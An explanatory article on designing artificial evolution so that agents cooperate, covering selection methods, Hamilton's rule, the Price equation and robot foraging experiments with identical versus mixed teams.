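# Designing artificial evolution so that agents cooperate: fitness criteria and selection parameters

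## How artificial evolution works and why it favours selfish agents

Artificial evolution produces agents, such as robot controllers or game-playing programs, without anyone writing out how they should behave. A designer starts with a population of random candidates, scores each one on a task, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats the cycle for hundreds of generations or more. Alan Turing suggested something similar in the 1950s because he thought a machine that could learn would be too difficult for a person to design directly. According to Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, the first experiments that evolved the behaviour of autonomous robots came in the early 1990s. Engineers now use the method to find controllers they could not easily have designed, and biologists use it to observe selection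 on a convenient timescale.

The procedure is fairly easy to reason about when each agent works alone, but much harder when agents affect one another's scores. An agent can then score well by being good at the task or by free-riding on others' efforts, and a rule that copies high scorers does not distinguish between the two.

### One generation

Each agent has a genome, a string of numbers or characters that determines how it behaves. In Floreano and Keller's robots, the genome encodes the connection strengths of a small neural network that receives sensor readings and drives the wheels. The first generation has random genomes, so it behaves randomly.

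The agent then acts in its environment for a while, and the designer's fitness criterion converts its behaviour into a performance score. In one of the experiments that Floreano and Keller describe, the genomes in each population of 80 took turns controlling a two-wheeled robot in a looping maze, and the criterion rewarded efficient movement. Within 100 generations, most of the robots got around without hitting anything. They also evolved two habits that the criterion did not specify. The best robots in every population drove with the side that held six of the eight distance sensors in front. They also settled at about half of their top speed, because the sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds and faster robots ran into walls. A criterion rewards results regardless of how the agent achieves them, which matters a good deal when the easiest way to get a high score is to exploit other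 agents.

Next, the designer's program picks parents, giving agents with higher scores a better chance. It may swap stretches between the parents' genomes (recombination, or crossover), and it changes a few characters at random (mutation). The offspring replace the old population, either all at once or one by one.

A much simpler version of the loop is useful for studying cooperation. Lichocki, Floreano and Keller (2013), in *Selection methods regulate evolution of cooperation in digital evolution*, gave each of 1,000 simulated agents a single gene with two possible values, cooperate or defect. Every generation they scored all the agents, drew 1,000 parents, flipped each offspring's gene with probability 0.001, and replaced the old population with the offspring. Each run lasted 1,000 generations. When they replaced one agent at a time instead of the whole population, cooperation evolved to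 very nearly the same levels, so the method of replacement seems not to matter much here.

### Score is not yet fitness

Engineers usually call the criterion a "fitness function" and the number it produces "fitness". Biologists use "fitness" to mean the expected number of offspring. The difference matters and is easy to overlook, so here "performance score" means the number from the trial and "fitness" means only expected offspring. The selection method is the rule that turns scores into offspring.

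The simplest such rule is proportionate selection. If agent *i* has score *fᵢ*, each draw picks it as a parent with probability

*fᵢ* / (*f₁* + *f₂* + … + *fₙ*).

If parents are drawn with probability proportional to their scores, and there are as many draws as agents, an agent's expected number of offspring is its score divided by the average score. For example, four agents that score 4, 3, 1 and 0 have an average of 2, so their expected numbers of offspring are 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. If the designer instead keeps only the top two and lets them reproduce equally, the numbers become 2, 2, 0 and 0. The second-best agent gains offspring and the third loses its chance to reproduce, even though no agent has changed its behaviour.

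Lichocki and colleagues point out that under proportionate selection, score and fitness are the same up to scaling, which is why mathematical models that skip scores correspond to this method. Doubling every score doesn't change the expected number of offspring, but adding a constant does. If each of the four agents gets ten extra points, say for finishing the trial, their expected offspring become 1.17, 1.08, 0.92 and 0.83. The ranking stays the same, but most of the best agent's advantage over the worst is gone. Selection strength is how much a difference in score changes the expected number of offspring, and a designer can weaken it drastically with a bonus that looks harmless.

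### What counts as cooperation

From here on, cooperation means behaviour that raises other agents' scores, whatever it does to the agent's own. Altruism is cooperation that lowers the agent's own score. Defection is benefiting from others' cooperation while avoiding the loss of score that cooperating would bring.

Definitions of cooperation vary in the literature. Floreano and Keller use the word only for acts from which both sides gain, and treat altruism separately. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, use it more broadly but require that the behaviour was favoured at least partly because it benefits the recipient. For example, an elephant's dung helps dung beetles, but the elephant is not cooperating with them by producing it. This condition can be hard to check, and the definition here leaves it out, but the distinction matters when evolved agents help one another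 as a by-product of something else.

West and colleagues also count the cost of an act over the actor's whole lifetime. They ask whether the act leaves the actor with more or fewer offspring than it would otherwise have had, not whether it does better or worse than its companions. In one of their examples, two agents form a group, and a cooperator gives up 1 to produce a benefit of 3, which the two share equally. The cooperator gets 1.5 back, so cooperating leaves it 0.5 better off whatever its partner does. A partner that contributes nothing gains 1.5, so the cooperator does worse than its partner but better than if it had not cooperated. West and colleagues class this as mutual benefit. They treat reciprocity the same way, because an agent that gives something up now and gets a larger return later has not been altruistic.

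### The prisoner's dilemma, by hand

Now change one thing in that example and let the whole benefit go to the partner. Helping costs the helper 1 and gives the partner 3. To keep scores from going below zero, which proportionate selection could not handle, add 1 to every outcome. The result is the game that Lichocki and colleagues used, with a benefit *B* of 3 and a cost *C* of 1:

| Score of | if the partner cooperates | if the partner defects |
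|---|---|---|
| a cooperator | 3 | 0 |
| a defector | 4 | 1 |

An agent scores 1 point more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever its partner does, but two agents score 3 each if both cooperate and only 1 each if both defect. Game theorists call any game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose a large population starts with half cooperators. Each agent meets one partner at random, and parents reproduce in proportion to their scores. A cooperator meets another cooperator half the time, so its expected score is ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5. A defector's is ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5. The average is 2. The update rule, in the form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), multiplies each type's share by its own fitness and divides by the average:

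next share of cooperators = 0.5 × 1.5 / 2 = 0.375.

In the second generation cooperators make up 37.5% of the population. They now score 0.375 × 3 = 1.125, defectors score 2.125, and the average is 1.75. The next share is 0.375 × 1.125 / 1.75, or about 24.1%. Three further rounds of the same arithmetic all but finish the cooperators off:

| Generation | Cooperators | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Average score |
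|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 37.5% | 1.13 | 2.13 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 24.1% | 0.72 | 1.72 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 11.8% | 0.35 | 1.35 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 3.4% | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.07 |

The gap between the two types is exactly 1 in every row, which is the amount a cooperator gives up by helping. With random pairing, cooperators and defectors receive the same amount of help on average, so the gap comes only from what cooperators give up. It would still be 1 whether the benefit were 3 or 300. The decline also speeds up, because a gap of 1 becomes larger relative to the average as the average falls.

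The last column shows the average score falling from 2 towards 1, although a population of cooperators would have scored 3. The algorithm is working correctly, but this result conflicts with the idea of evolution as an optimiser. In the maze, a robot's score depended only on its own genome, so copying the better robots raised the average. Here each agent's score also depends on who else is in the population, and every defector that selection adds makes the environment slightly worse for everyone. Proportionate selection compares agents only with others in the same generation, so it does not take into account that a population of cooperators would have scored higher.

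### Why a population of cooperators does not last

Defectors take over even when the population starts with almost all cooperators instead of an even split. With 1% defectors, cooperators score 2.97 and defectors 3.97, so the defectors' share rises to 1.33% in one generation. It keeps growing by roughly a third each generation while defectors are rare. Starting from a single defector among 1,000 agents, and assuming chance doesn't eliminate that first mutant, defectors reach half the population after a little over twenty generations, and five generations later only about 0.3% of the population are cooperators.

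Cooperators fail to invade a population of defectors. When cooperators make up 1% of the population, they score 0.03 and defectors score 1.03, so the cooperators' share falls to about 0.03% in one generation.

The concept that captures this asymmetry is the evolutionarily stable strategy, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price brought into wide use in 1973. Write π(*x*|*y*) for the score of strategy *x* against strategy *y*. A strategy σ is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy μ, one of two things holds:

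- π(σ|σ) > π(μ|σ), so a mutant does worse against the established strategy than that strategy does against itself; or
- π(σ|σ) = π(μ|σ) and π(σ|μ) > π(μ|μ), so a mutant that does equally well against the established strategy loses ground once it starts to meet its own kind.

Defection meets the first condition, since a defector among defectors gets 1 and a cooperator among them gets 0. Cooperation meets neither condition, because a defector among cooperators gets 4 while the cooperators get 3. Defection is therefore the only evolutionarily stable strategy in the game.

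Without mutation, a population with no defectors would stay that way, because copying cannot introduce a behaviour that no agent has. But at the mutation rate Lichocki and colleagues used, about one agent in a population of 1,000 changes type every generation, so a population of cooperators would soon have its first defector.

Akin proved in 1980 that under the replicator dynamics, the continuous-time version of the update rule, any strategy that always does worse than some alternative dies out in the limit, provided every strategy is present at the start. Cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is such a strategy. The result depends on how scores determine the next generation, and it does not hold for every process of improvement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hofbauer and Sandholm showed in 2011 that an always-inferior strategy can survive under two other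 plausible rules for switching strategies, in a four-strategy relative of rock-paper-scissors.

Much the same problem arises with robots. Floreano and Keller describe an arena with ten small robots, some small tokens that one robot could push, and some large tokens that needed at least two. Pushing a small token to the white wall gave one point to the robot that did it, while a large token gave one point to all ten. The group gained ten times as much from a large token, but the robots that pushed it worked harder for the same single point. When the robots in a group were unrelated, they invariably specialised in small tokens. Groups of clones mostly pushed the large ones, even though this put the individual robots pushing at a disadvantage. In an arena with only large tokens, where nobody in the group scored unless at least two robots pushed together, cooperative pushing evolved in all 20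 repetitions. Whether the same kind of robot, with the same kind of neural network, evolved to cooperate depended on how closely related the group was and what other ways it had to score.

### What the designer decides

The hand calculation rested on several settings that a designer can choose, unlike a biologist in the field. Each agent kept its own score, but the designer could have given it its team's score. The whole benefit of helping went to the partner, and as the shared-benefit case showed, splitting it differently can make helping raise the helper's own score. Agents produced offspring in strict proportion to their scores. Partners met at random, so relatedness, meaning how much more likely than chance an agent is to meet its own type, was zero. They also met only once, so they could not return favours. Designers sometimes choose such settings without much thought, and Lichocki and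 colleagues complain that researchers rarely justify their choice of selection method.

Altruism and selfishness here describe behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains that altruism in the biological sense requires no conscious intention to help. Likewise, the defectors in the example are "selfish" only in that they keep what they receive and give nothing. An agent that helps because helping is rewarded may stop when the incentives change, so evolving cooperative behaviour is not the same as evolving a disposition to pursue the good of others.

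## Predicting from costs and benefits whether cooperation will spread

Cooperators lost the game in our running example because they bore the cost of helping and received no more help than defectors did. To catch up, they have to receive more help than defectors, which requires them to meet one another more often than they would by chance. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out how much more often, in a condition now called Hamilton's rule. It weighs the cost of helping against the benefit and the likeness between helper and recipient. *The evolution of eusociality* (Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson, 2010), which argues against the rule, traces the basic idea to J. B. S. Haldane in 1955.

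### Deriving the rule

Let *p* be the share of cooperators in the population. Suppose the designer's program pairs an agent with its own type a fraction *r* of the time and otherwise picks its partner at random. A cooperator then meets another cooperator with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*, and a defector meets a cooperator with probability (1 − *r*)*p*. With a benefit *B*, a cost *C* and the baseline of 1, the mean scores are:

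- cooperators: 1 − *C* + *B*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*]
- defectors: 1 + *B*(1 − *r*)*p*

Subtracting the second from the first leaves *rB* − *C*. Cooperators spread when this difference is positive, that is, when *r* is greater than *C*/*B*. In the running game, *B* is 3 and *C* is 1, so the threshold is one third.

In a population that is half cooperators, with *r* at 0.5, cooperators meet other cooperators 75% of the time and score 2.25. Defectors meet cooperators 25% of the time and score 1.75. The population average is 2, so cooperators rise from 50% to 56.25% in one generation. With *r* at 0.2, cooperators score 1.8 and defectors 2.2, so cooperators fall to 45%.

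The difference in score between cooperators and defectors doesn't depend on the share of cooperators, so the threshold is the same whether they are rare or common. With random pairing, a population with 1% cooperators lost nearly all of them in a generation. When *r* is 0.5, a rare cooperator meets another about half the time and scores roughly 1.52 against the defectors' 1.02, so the cooperators' share grows from 1% to about 1.5%. The designer doesn't have to seed the population with cooperators, because mutation can supply them.

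Comparing mean scores settles the matter only under proportionate selection; other selection methods can move the threshold.

### What relatedness measures

The quantity *r* is relatedness, which Hamilton originally took to be the share of genes that two animals have in common through descent. This share is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins, so altruism spreads among siblings only if the benefit is more than twice the cost, and among cousins only if it is more than eight times the cost. Helping in the running game gives a benefit of three times its cost, so it would spread among siblings and die out among cousins.

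However, the derivation did not use descent. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (Van Veelen, 2018) defines *r* as the probability that a cooperator's partner cooperates minus the probability that a defector's partner does. Anything that makes these two probabilities differ produces relatedness. *The inclusive fitness controversy* (Birch, 2017) lists several causes in nature: animals may recognise kin, stay near where they were born, prefer the same habitat, or recognise a visible marker that goes with the gene for helping. Microbes can also pass the gene to their neighbours. Birch adds that the cause can affect whether cooperation lasts. For example, if agents find each other by a marker, a mutant that displays the marker but never helps will lower *r* as it spreads. Such a mutant cannot deceive a program that pairs agents by reading their genomes.

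Relatedness also depends on how similar agents are across the whole population. Nowak and colleagues give the formula (*Q* − *Q̄*)/(1 − *Q̄*), where *Q* is the average similarity of agents that interact and *Q̄* is the average similarity in the population. In the example with *r* at 0.5, partners have the same type 75% of the time and random pairs 50% of the time, so the formula gives 0.25/0.5, or 0.5 again. Starting every agent from the same template therefore creates no relatedness, because partners are no more alike than random pairs. A new defector meets cooperators as often as the cooperators do.

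### The Price equation

The same result follows from a more general piece of bookkeeping that George Price published in 1970. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, writes it as

*w̄* Δ*p̄* = Cov(*w*, *p*) + E(*w* Δ*p*).

Here *p* is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector, *w* is an agent's fitness, and a bar marks a population average. The left side is the change in the share of cooperators, multiplied by average fitness. The covariance is positive when cooperators have more offspring than average. The last term accounts for differences between parents and their offspring, such as those caused by mutation.

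The first generation of the original game is an easy check. Half the agents were cooperators, with an expected 0.75 offspring each, and half were defectors, with 1.25. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.125, which equals the fall in the share of cooperators from 50% to 37.5%. Flipping one gene in a thousand would add only 0.00025 to that share.

To get Hamilton's rule, write each agent's score as 1 − *Cp* + *Bq*, where *q* is the partner's type. Under proportionate selection scores can stand in for fitness. Leaving out mutation, the equation becomes

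*w̄* Δ*p̄* = (*rB* − *C*) Var(*p*), with *r* = Cov(*p*, *q*)/Var(*p*).

Defining *r* as the ratio of covariance to variance gives the same value as the difference between two probabilities, and it also works for traits that come in degrees. The variance, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for two types, affects the speed of change but not its direction.

### Losing in every group and gaining overall

Many experiments place agents in groups, and Price's equation can then separate what happens between groups from what happens inside them. Apply it once with whole groups as the units, then again to the members of each group. For groups of equal size, and without mutation, the result is

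*w̄* Δ*p̄* = Cov(*W*, *P*) + E[Cov_g(*w*, *p*)],

where *W* is a group's average fitness, *P* its share of cooperators, and Cov_g the covariance inside one group. The between-group term is positive when groups with more cooperators do better. The within-group term is negative whenever helping puts an agent behind its own companions.

Suppose two groups have ten members each, with nine cooperators in one group and one in the other. Everyone starts with 1 point, as before. Each cooperator gives up 1 point to provide a benefit of 3 points, which the other nine members share equally, so each gets a third of a point.

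| | Mostly cooperators | Mostly defectors | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators before | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 50% |
| Cooperator's score | 2.67 | 0 | 2.40 on average |
| Defector's score | 4.00 | 1.33 | 1.60 on average |
| Group's total score | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Cooperators among offspring | 86% | 0% | 60% |

In both groups, cooperators score 1.33 less than defectors and their share falls. Their share of the whole population rises from 50% to 60%, because the group made up mostly of cooperators produces 28 of every 40 offspring. In the equation, the between-group term is +0.32 and the within-group term is −0.12. Dividing their sum, 0.20, by the average score of 2 gives the rise of 0.10.

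Hamilton's rule gives the same answer without dividing the population into groups. On average, 80% of a cooperator's companions are cooperators, against 20% of a defector's, so *r* is 0.6 and *rB* − *C* is 0.8. Multiplying this by the variance of 0.25 gives 0.20 again. Birch notes that only the two-level form needs a population that divides into distinct groups. Artificial evolution often meets that requirement because the designer forms the groups.

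The gain lasts only while the groups differ. If nobody mixes the groups, defectors eventually take over each one. If the designer shuffles all the offspring into new groups at random, *r* returns to zero and cooperators again score 1 less than defectors. The agents here also keep their individual scores; scoring each group as a whole would remove the cooperators' disadvantage within it.

### Robots that could keep or share their food

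Biologists have found Hamilton's rule hard to test in the wild, because they must estimate the costs and benefits in offspring. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* (Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams, 2014) tested it in a bird population that researchers had followed since 1994. Birds whose own nests fail often help to feed another pair's chicks. The helpers' average relatedness to the brood was only 0.16, and each helper added about 0.29 young males to the next year's breeding population. Hatchwell and colleagues concluded that the benefits to relatives exceeded the helpers' survival cost. They also cite a review that found only 12 studies, across all kinds of organism, with enough data for an explicit test.

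Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, avoided the problem by setting the costs and benefits themselves. They simulated groups of eight small robots that could push eight food items to a white wall in an arena half a metre square. Each robot's 33 genes set the connection weights of its neural network, which drove the wheels and decided whether the robot kept or shared each item it delivered. If the robot kept the item, it received *c* points. If it shared the item, it received nothing and the other seven divided *b* points equally.

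To set relatedness, Waibel and colleagues filled the groups with different mixtures of clones:

| Make-up of a group of eight | Relatedness |
|---|---|
| Eight robots drawn at random | 0 |
| Three kinds of clone, 3 + 3 + 2 | about 0.25 |
| Three kinds of clone, 6 + 1 + 1 | about 0.54 |
| Two kinds of clone, 7 + 1 | about 0.75 |
| Eight copies of one robot | 1 |

In the 7 + 1 group, for instance, seven robots each have six copies of themselves among their seven companions, and the eighth has none. Averaged over all eight robots, the chance that a companion is a clone is 0.75. The robots looked identical, started in random positions and had no memory, so they could not favour their own clones.

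Waibel and colleagues tested each of these five levels of relatedness with each of five ratios of *c* to *b*. For each of the 25 combinations, they evolved 20 separate populations of 200 groups for 500 generations, using proportionate selection. They measured altruism as the proportion of delivered items that robots shared. This proportion started at about one half because the first genomes were random.

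Sharing always evolved to a high level when *r* was greater than *c*/*b* and fell close to zero when *r* was smaller. When the two were equal, average sharing stayed statistically indistinguishable from one half, but the separate populations drifted apart, as expected if selection no longer favoured either choice. The variance between them was more than ten times as large as when *r* was above or below *c*/*b*. When *r* differed from *c*/*b*, mutation kept populations from becoming perfectly generous or perfectly selfish, but they came closer to those extremes as the difference grew.

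Hamilton's rule correctly predicted the threshold for cooperation to spread, even though the robots' genetics broke several assumptions behind the rule's usual derivations. This makes the experiment a stronger test than it might appear. Theorists often assume that selection is weak, meaning that individuals differ only slightly in fitness. But when Waibel and colleagues gave 4,000 robots a single medium-sized mutation each in two of the treatments, the mutation changed the performance of more than 40% of them by over a quarter. In nearly 60% of cases, a mutation's effect also depended on what was at another position in the genome.

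However, the payoffs were designed to be additive. Sharing an item cost the giver *c* and gave the others *b* in total, no matter how many of them also shared. Sharing was also a single output that redirected points, which is much simpler than the coordinated pushing in the earlier experiments with large tokens. The results support using the rule with complicated controllers and strong selection, but the experiments didn't test it in cases where one agent's help changes the value of another's.

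The paper's use of "inclusive fitness" for the robots' scores could also mislead. Hamilton's inclusive fitness leaves out help received from others and adds the agent's effects on them, weighted by relatedness. The robots' scores counted items kept and help received, but not help given. If Waibel and colleagues had scored the robots by Hamilton's definition, they would have built his rule into the fitness criterion instead of testing it.

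### The dispute over how general the rule is

The year before the robot experiment appeared, Nowak and colleagues had argued that "Hamilton's rule almost never holds". They objected that inclusive fitness calculations require weak selection, pairwise interactions whose effects add up, and special population structures. In many models, they wrote, cooperation spreads when some quantity exceeds *c*/*b*, but that quantity is usually not relatedness, even in the simplest spatial models. Where the inclusive fitness method works, it gives the same answer as an ordinary calculation of who leaves more offspring, so they saw no reason to keep it.

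Some defenders of Hamilton's rule replied that Nowak and colleagues had put the wrong quantities into it. They had used payoffs from the game, while Hamilton's *b* and *c* are effects on the number of descendants after all competition. This is the difference between performance score and fitness. If offspring can only replace their parents' neighbours, an agent that gives a neighbour 3 points also gives its own offspring a stronger competitor, so the net benefit is less than 3 points. A designer who puts scores into the rule may get the wrong threshold in such a population, even if the rule is correct for fitness.

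The argument became heated, and 137 scientists signed one of the replies, according to Woodford (2019) in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution*, accused their critics of relying on dubious mathematics. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015), in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, answered that the 2010 model neither refuted kin selection nor offered new insights into insect societies. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, defend inclusive fitness against recent proposals to replace it in textbooks.

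Much of the disagreement comes from two ways of defining costs and benefits. The counterfactual method compares an agent's score when it helps with its score when it does not, holding everyone else's behaviour fixed, and compares the recipient's score with and without that help. The rule can fail under this definition. The other method uses data on a whole generation to fit a linear regression of offspring number on each agent's own type and its partner's. The rule then cannot fail, because the fitted *b* and *c* always reproduce the change that took place. Birch compares this to saying that a candidate wins a US presidential election if and only if they win more than 269 electoral votes. That statement is true, and a state-by-state breakdown of the result is informative, but neither forecasts the winner.

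Birch thinks the regression version is still useful for classifying explanations. If a behaviour reduces an agent's own number of offspring and spreads anyway, either the benefits are going disproportionately to its own type or something other than selection is causing the spread. Van Veelen's 2025 paper derives a family of rules, one for each way fitness might depend on the two partners' types. All of them get the direction of selection right, but they differ in whether their *b* and *c* describe the interaction or just summarise one generation. If these numbers stay constant as the population changes, that is a good sign that they describe the interaction. Allen (2025) welcomes this approach in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* but points out that it does not predict the outcome of selection either.

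The dispute is easier to settle in artificial evolution than in biology, because a designer often knows the payoffs before the run begins. Waibel and colleagues fixed *r*, *b* and *c* in advance, so their results could have contradicted the rule. A designer who instead estimates *b* and *c* from the generation that has just reproduced will always find that the rule fits, but will learn little about the next hundred generations.

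### When the payoffs do not add up

The game in the running example is additive because helping costs an agent 1 point whatever its partner does. Van Veelen calls this property equal gains from switching. A designer can test for it by checking whether helping a cooperator costs the same as helping a defector.

Now suppose that when both agents cooperate, each gets an extra amount *S*. The difference between cooperators' and defectors' mean scores becomes

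*rB* − *C* + *S*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*].

The bracket is the chance that a cooperator's partner also cooperates. This is an instance of Queller's rule, one of the family in van Veelen's 2025 paper, named after the biologist David Queller. The share of cooperators no longer drops out, so a single threshold is not enough. With *B* at 3 and *C* at 1, even a half-point change makes a considerable difference:

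| *S* | Cooperators decline from any start | Cooperators spread from any start | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | *r* below 0.17 | *r* above 0.29 | they spread only if already common enough |
| 0 | *r* below 0.33 | *r* above 0.33 | no range in between |
| −0.5 | *r* below 0.40 | *r* above 0.50 | they settle at a stable mixture with defectors |

All three are still prisoner's dilemmas. In the game with a positive *S*, at *r* = 0.25, cooperators take over if they start as more than a third of the population and die out if they start as less. A run that starts from random genomes, with about half the agents cooperating, would succeed, while one that relied on rare cooperative mutants would probably fail. Someone who tried only random starts might conclude that 0.25 is enough relatedness, then find that cooperation doesn't recover after an accident wipes out most of the cooperators.

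A negative *S* could arise if two agents' efforts partly duplicate each other. At *r* = 0.45, cooperators then increase when they are rare and decrease when they are common, and the population settles at about 45% cooperators. Raising *r* above one half will remove the defectors, but running evolution for longer will not.

Estimates of the benefit also become less reliable. With *S* at +0.5, help from a cooperating partner is worth 3.5 points to a cooperator and 3 to a defector. A linear regression combines these into one number, which changes with the mix of types even though the game stays the same.

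The problem can be larger in teams. A robot pushing a large token alone in Floreano and Keller's arena achieved nothing, so pushing has no single benefit to put into Hamilton's rule. An alternative, suggested by van Veelen's 2018 treatment of groups, is to score a cooperator and a defector in teams with every possible number of cooperators, then average each type's scores over the teams it will actually join. This requires twenty scores instead of two for a group of ten, but comparing the averages then predicts which type will gain under proportionate selection even when the payoffs are not additive.

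## Scoring individuals or scoring teams

So far, agents have competed on their own scores. When agents work in teams, a designer can instead compare the teams and breed from the members of the better ones. The designer also chooses whether to fill each team with copies of a single genome or with unrelated agents. The two choices are independent, so there are four ways to run the same experiment.

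They lead to very different results in the running game. Take teams of ten with the scoring from the two-group example, where a helper's nine companions share the benefit, and let half the population cooperate. Under proportionate selection, this is the share of cooperators one generation later:

| | Individual selection | Team selection |
|---|---|---|
| Identical teams | 75% | 75% |
| Mixed teams | 37.5% | 52.5% |

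When the members of each team are identical, cooperators work only with cooperators and score 3 each, while defectors work only with defectors and score 1 each. Comparing teams then gives the same result as comparing individuals, because all members of a team have the same score.

In mixed teams, cooperation falls to 37.5% under individual selection, as it did in the original game. Under team selection, it rises. Each cooperator adds 2 points to its team's total, and all ten members have the same chance of becoming parents, so a defector no longer has an advantage over its teammates.

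But swapping one defector for a cooperator raises the average score in a team of ten by only 0.2, whereas a team of ten cooperators averages 2 points more than a team of ten defectors. In general, cooperators have an advantage of *B* − *C* in identical teams, but only (*B* − *C*)/*N* in mixed teams of *N* members under team selection. In the two-level Price equation, identical teams and team selection both remove the effect of selection within groups, but random mixing leaves little difference between teams for selection to act on.

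When team-mates have different genomes, a designer has to balance aligning their interests against selecting efficiently. Individual scores show which genomes are good but reward agents for getting ahead of their team-mates. Team scores remove that reward but also hide most of the information about which agents did well. Teams whose members share one genome avoid both problems, but a team of ten tests one genome instead of ten.

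### Four algorithms

*Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Waibel, Keller and Floreano, 2009) compared teams of identical agents with mixed teams, each under both individual and team selection. Most earlier projects had used identical agents with team selection, and many others had used mixed teams with individual selection. Researchers rarely discussed why they had chosen one level of selection over the other.

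All four algorithms start from random genomes and use proportionate selection. To produce a new genome, the program picks two parents, recombines their genomes with a probability of 0.05, and then flips each of the 256 bits with the same probability, which changes about 13 bits per offspring. The algorithms differ in how they pick the parents and what they do with the new genome:

- Identical teams, individual selection: pick two robots from the whole population according to their own scores, and copy the new genome into every member of a new team.
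- Identical teams, team selection: pick two teams according to their total scores, and again fill a new team with copies.
- Mixed teams, individual selection: pick two robots according to their own scores and make a single new robot. Repeat this for every place in every team.
- Mixed teams, team selection: pick two teams according to their total scores, then a random member of each, however well or badly it did. Make a single new robot, and repeat for every place.

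Two robots in a mixed team may happen to share a parent, but two robots from different teams may too, so average relatedness is still zero.

### Three foraging tasks

The robots pushed the small and large tokens that Floreano and Keller describe in their review. Each population had 100 teams of ten robots and evolved in simulation for 300 generations. In every generation, each team foraged in ten three-minute trials. Waibel and colleagues ran every combination of algorithm and task 20 times, then tested the best team from the last generation of each run in 1,000 further trials.

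| Task | Tokens in the arena | Who scores | Best teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation needed | 6 small | the robot that delivers the token | mixed, individual selection |
| Cooperation without a cost | 4 large | all ten robots | identical, either kind of selection |
| Altruism | 6 small and 4 large | as above for each kind of token | identical, either kind of selection |

Every token was worth 1 point to each robot that scored, so a large one added ten points to the team's total.

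When the arena held only small tokens, mixed teams under individual selection collected all of them in most trials. Mixed teams under team selection did significantly worse than the other three combinations, because good robots in bad teams often left no offspring, while bad robots in good teams did. Selection could improve the robots only indirectly, by favouring teams with a better mix of genomes. Free-riding cannot have caused the poor result, because no robot could score from another's work.

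In the task with only large tokens, the best identical teams scored up to 70% higher than mixed ones. For mixed teams, it no longer mattered whether the algorithm selected individuals or teams, because every member of a team received the same points regardless of what it did.

Identical teams also scored highest when the arena held both kinds of token. Mixed teams reached similar total scores under individual and team selection, but with a different mix of tokens. Under individual selection they collected most of the small tokens and very few of the large ones, while under team selection they collected a larger proportion of the large tokens than of the small ones.

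The robots neglected large tokens because a large token took more work than a small one but earned the same single point. Robots that collected only small tokens also received points from their team-mates' large tokens, so they outscored their team-mates and had more offspring.

Waibel and colleagues call pushing a large token altruistic because robots that did so always scored less than team-mates that did not. West and colleagues' standard instead compares a robot's score with what that same robot would have scored otherwise. By that standard, pushing a large token was a sacrifice only if the robot could have spent the time collecting small ones.

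### Equal numbers of tests and better credit

Identical teams had one disadvantage in these comparisons because the program tested only 100 genomes per generation in identical teams, compared with 1,000 in mixed teams, although it tested each of the 100 in ten robots at once. To remove this difference, Waibel and colleagues cut the trials for identical teams from ten to one and the mixed population from 1,000 robots to 100. Both populations then had 100 genomes, each tested ten times.

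When there were only small tokens, this eliminated the lead that mixed teams had under individual selection. Mixed teams had done better because they tried more genomes, not because variety helped a team forage. But the original comparison is still the relevant one for an engineer with limited computing time, because both kinds of population used 1,000 team trials per generation and mixed teams performed better.

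Equalising the tests did not close the gap in the two tasks with large tokens. Waibel and colleagues therefore also changed how points were awarded, giving 5 points to each of the two robots that moved a large token instead of 1 point to all ten. The token still added ten points to the team's total. With this change, mixed teams under individual selection beat mixed teams under team selection in both tasks, but they still scored lower than identical teams.

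Neither the number of tests nor the sharing of credit fully explains why identical teams were better at cooperating. Waibel and colleagues suggest that robots in mixed teams had a harder problem. A robot in an identical team has to coordinate with only one kind of partner, which always behaves as it would. In a mixed team it has to coordinate with nine different partners, and its offspring will have nine new ones. This explanation seems plausible, but the experiments did not test it separately.

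Another run showed how strongly the credit rule affected mixed teams. For 300 generations, robots in an arena with small and large tokens received 5 points each when they moved a large one. They evolved to collect a larger proportion of the large tokens than of the small ones. The rule then changed to give every team member 1 point instead. By generation 500, the preference had reversed and team scores had fallen significantly. Some robots still pushed large tokens, which Waibel and colleagues attribute to the robots' simple neural networks, which could not reliably tell the two kinds apart.

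Average scores fell even though selection was working normally, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Teams of genetically identical robots kept the same foraging strategy when pushing large tokens began to lower the pushers' own scores, because a robot that outscored its clones still spread the same genome.

The 5-point rule works only if the designer can see who moved the token. In many tasks this is hard, and the designer can instead estimate each agent's contribution with methods such as difference scores.

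### When to use identical teams

Waibel and colleagues recommend mixed teams with individual selection for tasks that need no cooperation, and teams of identical agents for tasks that do. They consider identical agents the safer choice when a designer can't tell how much cooperation a task will require, but suggest using many such teams to reduce the risk that evolution settles too early on a mediocre solution. They advise against selecting mixed teams by team score in any cooperative task that does not reward specialisation.

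That last condition limits the advice considerably, because none of the three tasks gave an advantage to teams whose members did different jobs. Other work suggests that variety can help a great deal in tasks that do. Clones can still divide labour, since they can behave differently if they start in different places, learn from different experiences, or use different parts of their genome, much as the cells of a body do. But a designer who wants specialists may have to build in a way for clones to become different.

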